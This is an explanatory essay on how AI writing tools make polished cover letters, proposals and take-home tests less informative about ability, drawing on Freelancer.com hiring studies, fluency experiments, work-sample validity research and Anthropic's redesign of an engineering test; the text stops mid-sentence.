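# When Polished Output Stops Signaling Competence: What Happens to Evaluation Systems

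## Why polished work was taken as evidence of ability

Employers, teachers and reviewers often have to judge the ability of people they have never watched at work, and they have long relied partly on how well those people write. Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for single jobs such as building a website, is a typical case. An employer who posts a job there receives around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the economist Anaïs Galdin in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Each contains a price and a short written proposal. The employer wants to know which applicants would finish the job and do it well, but the applications don't show this directly. The employer therefore infers that a person who has read the posting closely and answered it in clear, specific prose can probably do the work.

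This was a sensible inference for a long time. Galdin and co-author Jesse Silbert found that, before AI writing tools arrived, tailored proposals on the site predicted successful completion. Programs such as ChatGPT now let nearly anyone produce a fluent, tailored proposal in minutes, and they also write essays, code and research papers. Evaluators in many fields therefore have to ask how much they can still infer about ability from polished work.

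Polish means the qualities a judge can see without checking the content, such as fluency, tidy structure, tailored wording, a confident tone and length. A signal is something an evaluator can observe and uses to infer a quality nobody can see directly, such as ability. On Freelancer.com, the polish of a proposal is a signal of the freelancer's skill.

Screening accuracy is how closely an evaluator's estimates of people's ability match their actual ability. Validity is how well a test score reflects the ability it should measure, and researchers often express it as a correlation with later performance. If an employer marked each of the 60 proposals for quality, the validity of the marks would be their correlation with how well the 60 freelancers would do the job. An employer with valid marks can still screen badly by giving them too much or too little weight.

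### Good writing took skill and time

Evaluators relied on polish partly because it correlated with the qualities they were looking for. The economist Judd Kessler, writing in Knowledge at Wharton, notes that firms sometimes have to sort through 250 or more candidates for a position, and that a cover letter used to give them evidence of a candidate's quality and interest. People with strong writing skills and impressive backgrounds could produce a good letter more easily. Tying one's experience to a particular posting also took hours, which few people would spend on a job they did not much want.

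Both inferences depend on how hard the work is to produce. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, borrows from evolutionary biology the condition that a signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for the honest. The economist Michael Spence formalised the same condition in his model of job-market signalling. Weak applicants could always have written excellent letters with enough time and help, but most did not find it worth the trouble.

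Some direct evidence links features of a text to its author's ability. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites James Pennebaker and Laura King's finding that students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments also tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades. Writers knew that readers drew such conclusions and tried to exploit this. In Oppenheimer's poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and nearly two-thirds said they used a thesaurus to do so. But a thesaurus only changes the words, so these students still had to do much of the work of writing the essay.

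### Easy reading affects judgments of truth and ability

The other reason was psychological, and it would apply even if good writing had never been connected with ability. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for the ease with which a person takes in information, and they have found that people use this feeling of ease when they judge other things.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", such as "Osorno is in Chile". The statements appeared on a white screen, some in easily legible blue or red and others in less legible green, yellow or light blue. Although colour has no bearing on where a city lies, the students judged the easily legible statements true more often than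 chance and the less legible ones true at about the chance rate.

Later work has reproduced this effect and shown that it is small. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied the contrast of the text and whether participants had already read a paraphrase of the statement. On a six-point truth scale, high contrast raised the average rating from 4.26 to 4.36 in one experiment and from 4.08 to 4.32 in another. Having read a paraphrase made more difference, raising the averages from 4.09 to 4.52 and from 3.79 to 4.61. Vogel and colleagues argue that people weight a cue by how relevant it seems, and use less relevant cues when they have nothing better. Contrast may therefore have a stronger effect when it is the only cue available. If they are right, polish should sway an employer who has only the proposals more than one who can also look up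 each freelancer's past jobs, although their experiments did not involve hiring. Good prose also makes a text easier to understand, which arguably makes it more like repetition than like contrast.

Oppenheimer ran five experiments with Stanford undergraduates to test whether ease of reading also changes what readers think of an author. In the first, 71 students each read an excerpt from a personal statement for graduate school and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original, while others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

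Mechanical replacement can produce bad writing, so Oppenheimer also ran the procedure in reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale for the simplified text and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, fifty-one students read the same essay in either Times New Roman or an italic decorative font. The instructions were in the matching font so that students would attribute the choice to the experimenter. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 in the plain font and 4.04 in the decorative one.

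These samples are small, and some of the statistics are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The difference between fonts is significant only on a one-tailed test. For the admissions essays, Oppenheimer reports a p-value below 0.05 for the overall comparison of the three versions, but the F statistic (2.46 with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) gives about 0.09. The simpler correlation between complexity and rejection is significant at the 0.05 level. Oppenheimer also tested whether difficulty of reading accounted for the lower ratings, and the result was significant in only one of three experiments.

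Oppenheimer's readers judged writing with long words more harshly, while Pennebaker and King found that students who used long words tended to get better grades. Both results can be true because able students may use long words where they fit, whereas Oppenheimer inserted them where they did not. Still, the results suggest that writing features associated with ability do not always improve readers' impressions of an author.

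Specialists may also respond differently from students. For *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to change their readability but not their content, then asked 32 management faculty to rate the competence of the research. The easy version of each passage received the lowest rating, which Armstrong took as modest support for the idea that obscure writing brings prestige. However, harder versions of two passages scored slightly below the originals, so the faculty may simply have preferred text that read like an ordinary journal article. Oppenheimer similarly allowed that experts, who find their own jargon easy to read, may take its absence as the mark of an outsider. What counts as polish therefore depends partly on the reader, and a plain style that impresses students may look amateurish to a referee.

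### The Dr. Fox lecture

The halo effect is a broader tendency for a good impression of one quality to raise a judge's ratings of other qualities. In a well-known 1973 study of the effect in teaching, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the subject, though he knew nothing about it. According to Armstrong, he gave an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant humour, followed by half an hour of discussion. Across three sessions, 55 psychiatrists, social workers, educators and other professionals heard the lecture, and none realised that it was nonsense. The magazine Significance reports that in a questionnaire at a session for psychiatrists and psychologists, everyone agreed that Dr. Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90%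 agreed that the material was well organised.

The study had no comparison lecture with real content and did not measure what the audience learned. Ware acknowledged the lack of a learning measure a year later in a follow-up with Reed Williams, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974). They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He delivered three versions, with 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, once expressively, with enthusiasm and humour, and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test.

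| Delivery | Teaching points | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Students rated the fullest lecture well above the thinner ones when the delivery was flat. When it was expressive, their ratings did not reliably distinguish a lecture with 26 teaching points from one with 4, although their test scores still fell with the content. This is better evidence than the original lecture that an attractive delivery can make judges insensitive to substance. But expressive delivery also had some value, since students who saw it scored higher on the test, and those who heard 4 points delivered expressively did as well as those who heard 26 delivered flatly. Ware and Williams could not say whether the students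 who saw expressive lectures had learned more or had only tried harder on the test.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the 1973 film to several new samples of students and obtained favourable ratings in every sample. They also asked the students whether they had learned anything. The students had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it, so the idea that Dr. Fox gave audiences an illusion of learning looks wrong. The halo effect raised students' answers to a general question about satisfaction but had little effect on their answers to a specific question about learning.

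### Lost information and failure to discount

When polished work becomes easy to produce, evaluation can suffer in two ways. Polish may become weaker evidence of ability, so a rational evaluator gives it less weight and has less information to judge by. Or the evaluator may keep rewarding polish regardless of how much it still reveals about ability.

Suppose, for example, that 30 of the employer's 60 applicants could do the job well. Before AI, 24 of these 30 wrote a polished proposal, as did 6 of the 30 weaker applicants. A polished proposal therefore had an 80% chance (24 out of 30) of coming from an able applicant, and a plain one had a 20% chance. Now suppose that 54 applicants use AI to submit polished proposals and 6 write plain ones themselves, and that half of each group is able. Able and weaker applicants now submit polished proposals at the same rate (27 out of 30), so the chance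 that an applicant is able is 50% whether the proposal is polished or plain.

An employer who understands the change will estimate that every applicant has a 50% chance of being competent. That estimate is right on average but doesn't help the employer choose between applicants, so screening accuracy falls even though the employer has reasoned correctly. Stafford describes this from the hiring side, where proposals get better while their reliability as signals collapses.

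An employer who reads proposals in the old way will instead put 54 people at 80% and 6 people at 20%. This employer will pay too much for polished applicants and pass over three able people because they wrote their own proposals. These mistakes add to the loss of information from the signal, which is the same in both cases.

In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an admissions essay printed either normally or with low toner, which left the text faint and streaked. They rated the author of the faint copy as more intelligent, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer argues that the students could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people can allow for how easy a text is to read when the cause is obvious. A proposal written with AI usually has no visible sign of why it reads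 easily. Overcorrection is also a risk, since an employer who has become suspicious of smooth prose may mark down people who write well without help.

The remedy depends on this distinction. Warning evaluators about polish, or adjusting their scores for it, can help when they fail to discount it. Neither measure restores information that the proposals have lost, so employers who face that problem need other evidence, such as a record of completed jobs. Employers on Freelancer.com do seem to have discounted polish, since the Tuck School of Business reports that their willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply once AI tools arrived.

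## Cover letters and pitches: what the hiring studies measured

Much of the direct evidence on how AI writing affects screening comes from hiring, and the two largest studies use records from Freelancer.com. The platform logs every proposal and bid, the employer's choice, and the employer's rating of the finished job. Researchers can use these records to check whether employers favored tailored proposals and whether the workers who wrote them earned higher ratings.

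### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications. They used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to score the proposals on nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the posting and understood the task. The other four concerned general quality, including clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, but proposals copied almost word for word from the freelancer's own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The final score runs from 0 to 18.

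They then estimated how employers weighed this score against price, and whether it predicted good work.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

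Before AI, a freelancer whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher could ask for about $26 more and have the same chance of getting the job. Employers had good reason to pay this premium, since freelancers with such proposals were about 5 percentage points more likely to do five-star work. By 2024 the relationship had vanished, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of the old size. Yet employers still behaved as if a better proposal were worth $15. They may not have discounted the proposals enough, or they may still have learned something from them that completion ratings don't capture. The ratings also cover only freelancers whom employers hired, which tends to hide a real relationship between proposal quality and performance.

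The score had been informative because it reflected effort. The average freelancer took about a minute and a half between opening a posting and applying. When the same freelancer took longer, the proposal usually scored higher, and freelancers who took longer also did better work. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool, which writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88, and those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers cannot see it.

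Before AI, employers valued tailoring but placed no detectable value on the four questions about general quality, so proposals had mainly been evidence of attention to the particular job. Scores were more spread out in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do the job well.

### How the simulation works

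These records cannot show whether employers began to hire less able freelancers, because Freelancer.com has no independent measure of ability and AI was changing coding work at the same time as proposals. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information.

Each freelancer in the model has an ability and a lowest payment they would accept for the job. They choose a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. As in Spence's theory, effort is easier for abler people. Galdin and Silbert used hiring data from before ChatGPT to estimate how much extra effort or a lower bid improved a freelancer's chances. They assumed that freelancers add effort until more would not be worth the trouble, so they could infer from each freelancer's effort how hard it was for them, and from that their ability.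 They inferred the lowest acceptable payment from bids in a similar way. From employers' choices, they then estimated that employers value one standard deviation of ability at about $52.

In these estimates, the proposal score has a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Reputation, country and how quickly a freelancer reaches the posting together explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able freelancers also tend to have somewhat higher costs (a correlation of 0.19).

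The simulation then removes the proposals. Employers see only the bids and background characteristics, and assume each freelancer has the average ability of people with the same background. Suppose two freelancers share a background, the stronger bids $120 and the weaker $90, and the employer would value the stronger one's work at $60 more. With informative proposals, the employer hires the stronger freelancer, because the extra $30 buys $60 of extra value. Without them, the employer can't tell who is stronger and hires the cheaper one.

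Across the simulated market, freelancers in the top fifth for ability win 19% fewer jobs and those in the bottom fifth win 14% more. These are relative changes, so a top freelancer's 5% chance of winning a job would drop to about 4%. Able freelancers with high costs, who cannot compete on price, have the largest loss, at 24%. The average winning bid falls by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before, because they pay less for weaker work. The combined gains of employers and freelancers fall by only 1%.

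The 19% and 14% depend on how the model measures ability, which it estimates from the effort freelancers put into proposals, not from job results. The model also separates ability from whatever else employers like about a freelancer's background, which has a large effect. Employers valued a freelancer with a high reputation about $87 more than a newcomer with the same measured ability. They may therefore learn much more about competence from reputation than the 3% figure suggests. The simulation also removes all the information in proposals, although employers in 2024 were still giving them some weight, so its figures are better read as estimates of what a complete loss would do than of what has happened.

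### What employers did when the AI tool arrived

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after Freelancer.com launched its AI tool on 19 April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September that year. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the job posting. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare freelancers with and without access.

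Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written generic proposals gained most from access to it, which narrowed the gap between them and careful writers. Most users added little of their own, and over three-quarters of AI-assisted proposals went out within a minute of the click.

After the launch, employers quickly began to give tailoring less weight. The link between tailoring and callbacks (here, when an employer opens a private conversation with an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the link with callbacks fell by 36% even for proposals written without it, compared with 70% for AI-assisted proposals. People who still tailored their own proposals thus lost part of the reward for doing so. Employers who had hired on the platform before the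 launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with just over a quarter for those who had not.

The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the platform, grew 22% stronger. Reputation counted for about as much as before when employers made their final choice from the people they had talked to, but a newcomer without reviews has less chance of reaching that stage.

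Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Average bids and winning bids also stayed level. They suggest that employers made up for the less informative proposals by relying on work histories. The evidence for these results is weaker than their evidence on callbacks, because it comes from charts of market-wide trends over about five months. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so some freelancers already had good AI help. A stable completion rate also does not show who did the work or how well they did it.

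### Experiments on applicants and recruiters

Unlike the two Freelancer.com studies, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) could check employers' judgments against writers' actual ability, because the researchers knew the writers' backgrounds. They recruited 343 writers in spring and summer 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some wrote pitches for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others for new businesses in retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one of the two fields but wrote for both, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the pitch.

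The evaluators were 801 people with experience in hiring or investing. Most read eight pitches and estimated the chance that each writer had experience in the field. The researchers told them which pitches the writers had produced with ChatGPT's help.

ChatGPT raised the average quality rating slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. Evaluators allowed for this, putting the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% whether or not the writer had used ChatGPT. About half of the writers were experts. But evaluators found it harder to tell which ones, and Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4 to 9%.

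The two ends of that range measure different things. The 4% is an increase in the evaluators' uncertainty, calculated as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability they gave that a writer was an expert. Uncertainty is highest when they answer 50% and falls as they become more confident. On average, it matches their squared error, which is the squared gap between *p* and the truth (1 for an expert, 0 for a non-expert), only if their confidence is justified. Without ChatGPT, their average uncertainty was 0.17, but their mean squared error was 0.30. Always answering 50% would have produced a lower error, 0.25, so even without ChatGPT the evaluators were more confident in their judgments of the pitches than they should have been.

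The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to changes among judgments that are already close to the truth. With ChatGPT, the share of judgments in the most accurate category fell from 22% to 19%, but the share in the least accurate also fell, from 17% to 16%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so mean squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT clearly made evaluators less certain, but there is only weak evidence that it made their judgments worse on average.

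Evaluators also said they would pay about $2 more, on a base of $37, for a background check or market research when a writer had used ChatGPT. But they did not have to spend any money, and the exercise had lower stakes than real hiring.

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to ordinary recruitment. In spring 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands each had about an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the firm, who did not know about the two groups, then graded each application and rated how likely they would be to invite the student to an interview.

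ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grades by 0.22 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. The clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs. But recruiters' willingness to interview a student depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well it explained the student's motivation. ChatGPT did not reliably improve either, although 73% of students' conversations with it included requests about the content of the motivation section. It cut grammatical errors by more than a third, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

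Students with ChatGPT were not detectably more likely to get an interview, but the sample of 137 was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The grades became less informative because weak letters improved more than strong ones. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the range.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some recruiters knew which letters involved AI, while the others knew only that some letters did. The informed recruiters gave higher grades to the best letters written without AI and were more willing to interview their writers. They did not treat weak or average letters differently. Recruiters needed this information because they were no better than chance at recognising which letters involved AI. Good writers who work without AI may therefore benefit from disclosure of AI use, if recruiters can trust it.

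### The language barrier

AI help may also make hiring fairer. A programmer who writes awkward English may still write excellent code, and an employer who marks down their proposal for the English penalises them for something that has little to do with the job. If a tool corrects the English, the proposal should become a more valid measure of ability.

The best evidence for this comes from a field experiment that Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave randomly selected jobseekers on an online work platform a program that suggested corrections to their résumés. According to Abbas Nejad and colleagues, only 20% of the participants came from English-speaking countries, and the error rate in résumés written without the program was 8%. Cui and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding that jobseekers given the program had better employment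 outcomes and that employers were no less satisfied.

That last finding separates two explanations of why good writing gets people hired. If employers had been using good writing as a signal of ability, the program would have let weaker workers pass as stronger ones, and employers should have been less satisfied with the people they hired. They were not, so Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton favour the explanation that the program made the résumés clearer, which made it easier for employers to see what the applicants could do.

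Cowgill and colleagues found a similar effect for some applicants in their experiment. ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by about 19% on the logarithmic measure for writers from English-speaking countries, but lowered them by about 16% for writers from other countries. They estimate that in the second group ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts' pitches, which made the experts easier to spot. They suggest that an expert with limited English still knows the field's vocabulary and can use it to guide ChatGPT, whereas a non-expert with limited English lacks that vocabulary. However, the evaluators' uncertainty did not differ reliably between the two groups.

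Better screening within a group does not necessarily remove that group's disadvantage. In the same experiment, ChatGPT made it easier for evaluators to find the experts among writers from non-English-speaking countries, but it raised those writers' ratings by only about 2%, compared with about 7% for writers from English-speaking countries. This difference is marginally significant. Conversely, a tool that brought everyone's English up to the same standard would remove an unfair penalty without helping employers choose among the people who had suffered from it.

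The argument also depends on how much of a barrier imperfect English was. The students in the Dutch experiment had taken degrees taught in English, and their error rate without ChatGPT was only 2.8%, so correcting their grammar could not change much. On Freelancer.com, employers of coders placed no detectable value on general writing quality even before AI, which suggests that cleaner English alone would have won freelancers few extra jobs. When a job involves writing in English, a tool that corrects mistakes in the application hides information the employer needs.

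### Why the studies disagree about harm

Galdin and Silbert's simulation shows a fall in the hiring of able freelancers, while Cui and colleagues observed a stable market. This is the sharpest contrast between the studies, but the two findings are more compatible than they look. In the simulation, the share of postings that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. Most of the harm is in who gets the jobs, which Cui and colleagues did not measure. Galdin and Silbert's own records also show little overall disruption, since hiring and completion rates after ChatGPT were 97% and 99% of their earlier levels.

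The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Winning bids fall by 5% in the simulation but stayed level in the months that Cui and colleagues studied. In Galdin and Silbert's longer records, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108. But the average of all bids fell at almost the same rate, so the drop may be unrelated to the loss of information from proposals.

The harm from a bad hire also depends on the kind of job. Freelancer.com employers can look up an applicant's reviews, and a bad choice on a $100 task does limited damage. In the simulation they also get a discount, because the weaker freelancers they hire bid less. A firm that offers every new graduate the same salary gets no such discount to offset a weaker hire, who may stay for years. Graduates also have short work histories, so the firm has less other evidence to judge them by when cover letters become uninformative.

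But such firms usually interview people before hiring them. *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026) reports on a study in which Norwegian recruiters said they now give cover letters very little weight and rely more on interviews. If their accounts are accurate, a misleading letter is less likely to decide who gets the job, though it could still affect who gets an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues used their results to model a market of this kind and estimated that AI-written letters reduce its efficiency by up to 0.8%, close to the 1% loss in the Freelancer.com simulation.

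Some of the results may also be out of date. The Dutch students' interview chances did not improve partly because GPT-3.5 was poor at explaining why a particular person wanted a particular job. Current models write much better. If they can explain motivation convincingly, which is the part of the letter recruiters care about most, applicants who use them might get more interviews, at least until recruiters learn to discount that part too. The gain in accuracy for writers from non-English-speaking countries could also shrink as the tools come to need less guidance, if that gain arose because experts could guide ChatGPT and non-experts could not.

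The studies tested different kinds of help. The program in the 2021 experiment suggested changes to text that jobseekers had already written about their own experience. Freelancer.com's tool reads the posting and writes the whole proposal, so it supplies the evidence of attention that employers had been paying for. A single tool can do both, depending on how people use it. Cui and colleagues found that when freelancers spent about three minutes longer on an AI draft than they usually did before sending it, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. This may mean employers still notice and reward the freelancer's own contribution. But freelancers may also spend more time on the jobs that suit them best, where they would have done better anyway.

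## Work samples, coding tests and portfolios

Employers who doubt what applicants write about themselves can give them a work sample, a test in which the candidate does a piece of the job. A programmer might speed up a slow program, or a lawyer might draft part of a patent. This gives more direct evidence of ability than a cover letter, because the employer can run the program and see whether it is faster.

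Psychologists who study hiring distinguish samples of the behaviour a job requires from signs, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, that are expected to lead to it. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods designed around a particular job, including work samples, tend to predict performance better than tests of general traits.

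### What the validity figures mean

The figures behind this conclusion come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It revised widely cited validity estimates (correlations with later job performance) that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Share of top-half scorers who perform above the median |
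|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the 2022 correlations into the share of hires who would perform better than the median applicant. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution and an employer hires the top-scoring half, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. An employer who gave 60 applicants a work sample and hired the 30 highest scorers would get about 18 people who perform better than the median applicant, compared with 15 from a random draw. Choosing more strictly helps, and the top tenth of scorers would perform, on average, about 0.58 standard deviations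 better than the average applicant.

The estimates fell because earlier researchers had misapplied a standard correction. People whom an employer has already selected with a test differ less in their scores than applicants do, which lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. The adjustment is often large in studies that test applicants and follow those who get the job. Earlier researchers applied the same large adjustment to all studies, but about 80% of them tested current employees, most of whom were not selected with the test, and for these the adjustment should usually be small. Work samples lost the most from the revision and fell from first place to fourth, behind the two methods above them in the table and a kind of scored biographical questionnaire. Cognitive ability tests may be weaker still, since Sackett and colleagues also give a newer estimate of 0.23.

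The validity of a hiring method varies a good deal between workplaces. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but in about one setting in ten their validity is below 0.18. For work samples, the equivalent figure is 0.21, which makes them somewhat more dependable than the averages suggest. Work samples are less useful for entry-level jobs in which people learn the work after they start.

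The research predates AI tools that can do the tasks, and the estimates do not separate supervised tests from take-home tests. The 0.33 figure is therefore best read as the validity of work samples that candidates completed themselves.

### When nobody watches the candidate

A take-home test is informative only if the candidate did the work, the task was hard for weaker candidates, and candidates' scores differed. Before AI, a candidate could get a friend to help, but the friend had to be good at the job and willing to spend hours on the test.

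Suppose half of the candidates give the task to an AI tool, regardless of their ability, and the tool's scores have the same average and spread as those of people who work alone. The correlation between scores and job performance then halves, from 0.33 to about 0.17, slightly below that of an unstructured interview. If the tool outscores most people, the harm to hiring is greater than the correlation indicates, because most of the top-ranked candidates will have used it. The employer then hires mainly from people whose scores don't measure their own ability.

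A ban on AI would solve this only if candidates obeyed it. Allowing AI removes the dishonesty, but the task may still be too easy and the scores too similar. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem with one of its tests.

### Anthropic's take-home test

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes a take-home test that Hume designed to help Anthropic hire performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024. They receive a slow program for a simulated chip and try to reduce the number of clock cycles it needs, originally within four hours. Anthropic normally asks candidates to complete take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI here because its engineers use it at work. Hume expected models to struggle to solve such a long problem completely, so candidates would still have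 to show their own skill.

The test worked well for over a year. One early candidate scored far above the others and, soon after joining, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with little experience on paper, and Anthropic felt able to hire them because of their scores.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result from the four-hour test. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test from that point, and cut the time to two hours. This version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark in under an hour. Opus 4.5 then stalled at a limit that most people also thought was final, but it got past that limit after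 Hume told it what cycle count was possible. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

Economists call an outcome separating when able and less able people send different signals, and pooling when they send the same one. Once the best strategy was to let Claude do everything, strong and weak candidates would probably submit similar programs. The test was therefore heading towards pooling, even though every candidate was following the rules.

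Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume was reluctant, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people still contributed a lot when they worked with AI on the job and should be able to show that in a test. Other colleagues suggested passing only candidates who scored substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two-hour test understanding the problem. Claude works much faster, so candidates who tried to direct it might always be catching up with what it had already done.

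Hume first tried a new problem based on a difficult optimisation from Anthropic's own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with similar problems, so the model had plenty of relevant training data. Hume then tried a set of puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, in which candidates write programs with a tiny, unusual instruction set and score better for using fewer instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tested it on, and colleagues confirmed that people could outperform the model. Candidates can still use AI, for example to build a debugging tool, and the test is partly meant to show how well they judge when a tool is worth building.

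The new test resembles the job less than the original did, and that resemblance was part of the appeal of work samples. Hume chose puzzles unlike anything the model had seen, and regrets the loss of realism. A set of unfamiliar puzzles is arguably closer to a test of general reasoning, which predicts job performance no better than a work sample, and perhaps worse, according to Sackett and colleagues' figures. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figures, and there had been little time to see how the people hired with the test would perform. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.5, and these may be able to solve the puzzles.

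### Portfolios and public code

A portfolio is finished work that the candidate has chosen to show. It can cover projects that took months, which no test can. But the employer did not set the task and does not know how long it took or who helped, so a portfolio was weaker evidence of authorship than a supervised test even before AI. A polished app or website now takes much less effort to make.

There is little evidence on how much less informative portfolios have become as a result. Sackett and colleagues give no validity figure for them, and the hiring studies in the previous section examined written applications. Employers who use portfolios are therefore relying mostly on a plausible argument.

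Public code has a little more support as a sign of competence. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and offer changes, and the hosting site usually records who contributed what. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, in which a higher rank in projects with merit-based promotion was associated with wages up to 18% higher. Such a rank should be harder to obtain with AI than a folder of one's own projects, because contributors have to convince other developers that their work is good. But the study is more than a decade old, and it measured wages, which are only a rough guide to how well people work. AI has since made contributions easier to produce, which also gives maintainers more to check.

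### The case for testing people with AI

Testing what people can do without AI may seem pointless if they will have it at work every day. A work sample is supposed to resemble the job, so when the job involves AI, a test without it measures something else and may reject people who are slow on their own but very good at directing the tools.

This is a good argument for letting candidates use AI, but a test still can't distinguish between candidates if AI has made their results alike. If they all submit roughly the program that Claude would have written, the employer can't tell what each person would add to Claude's work, which it could get without hiring any of them. At Anthropic, according to Hume, performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, systems design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. These skills are hard to test objectively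 in a couple of hours.

The argument also depends on whether people who produce good work with AI can tell when it is wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software developers who had to use Trio, an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. That group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging.

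Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

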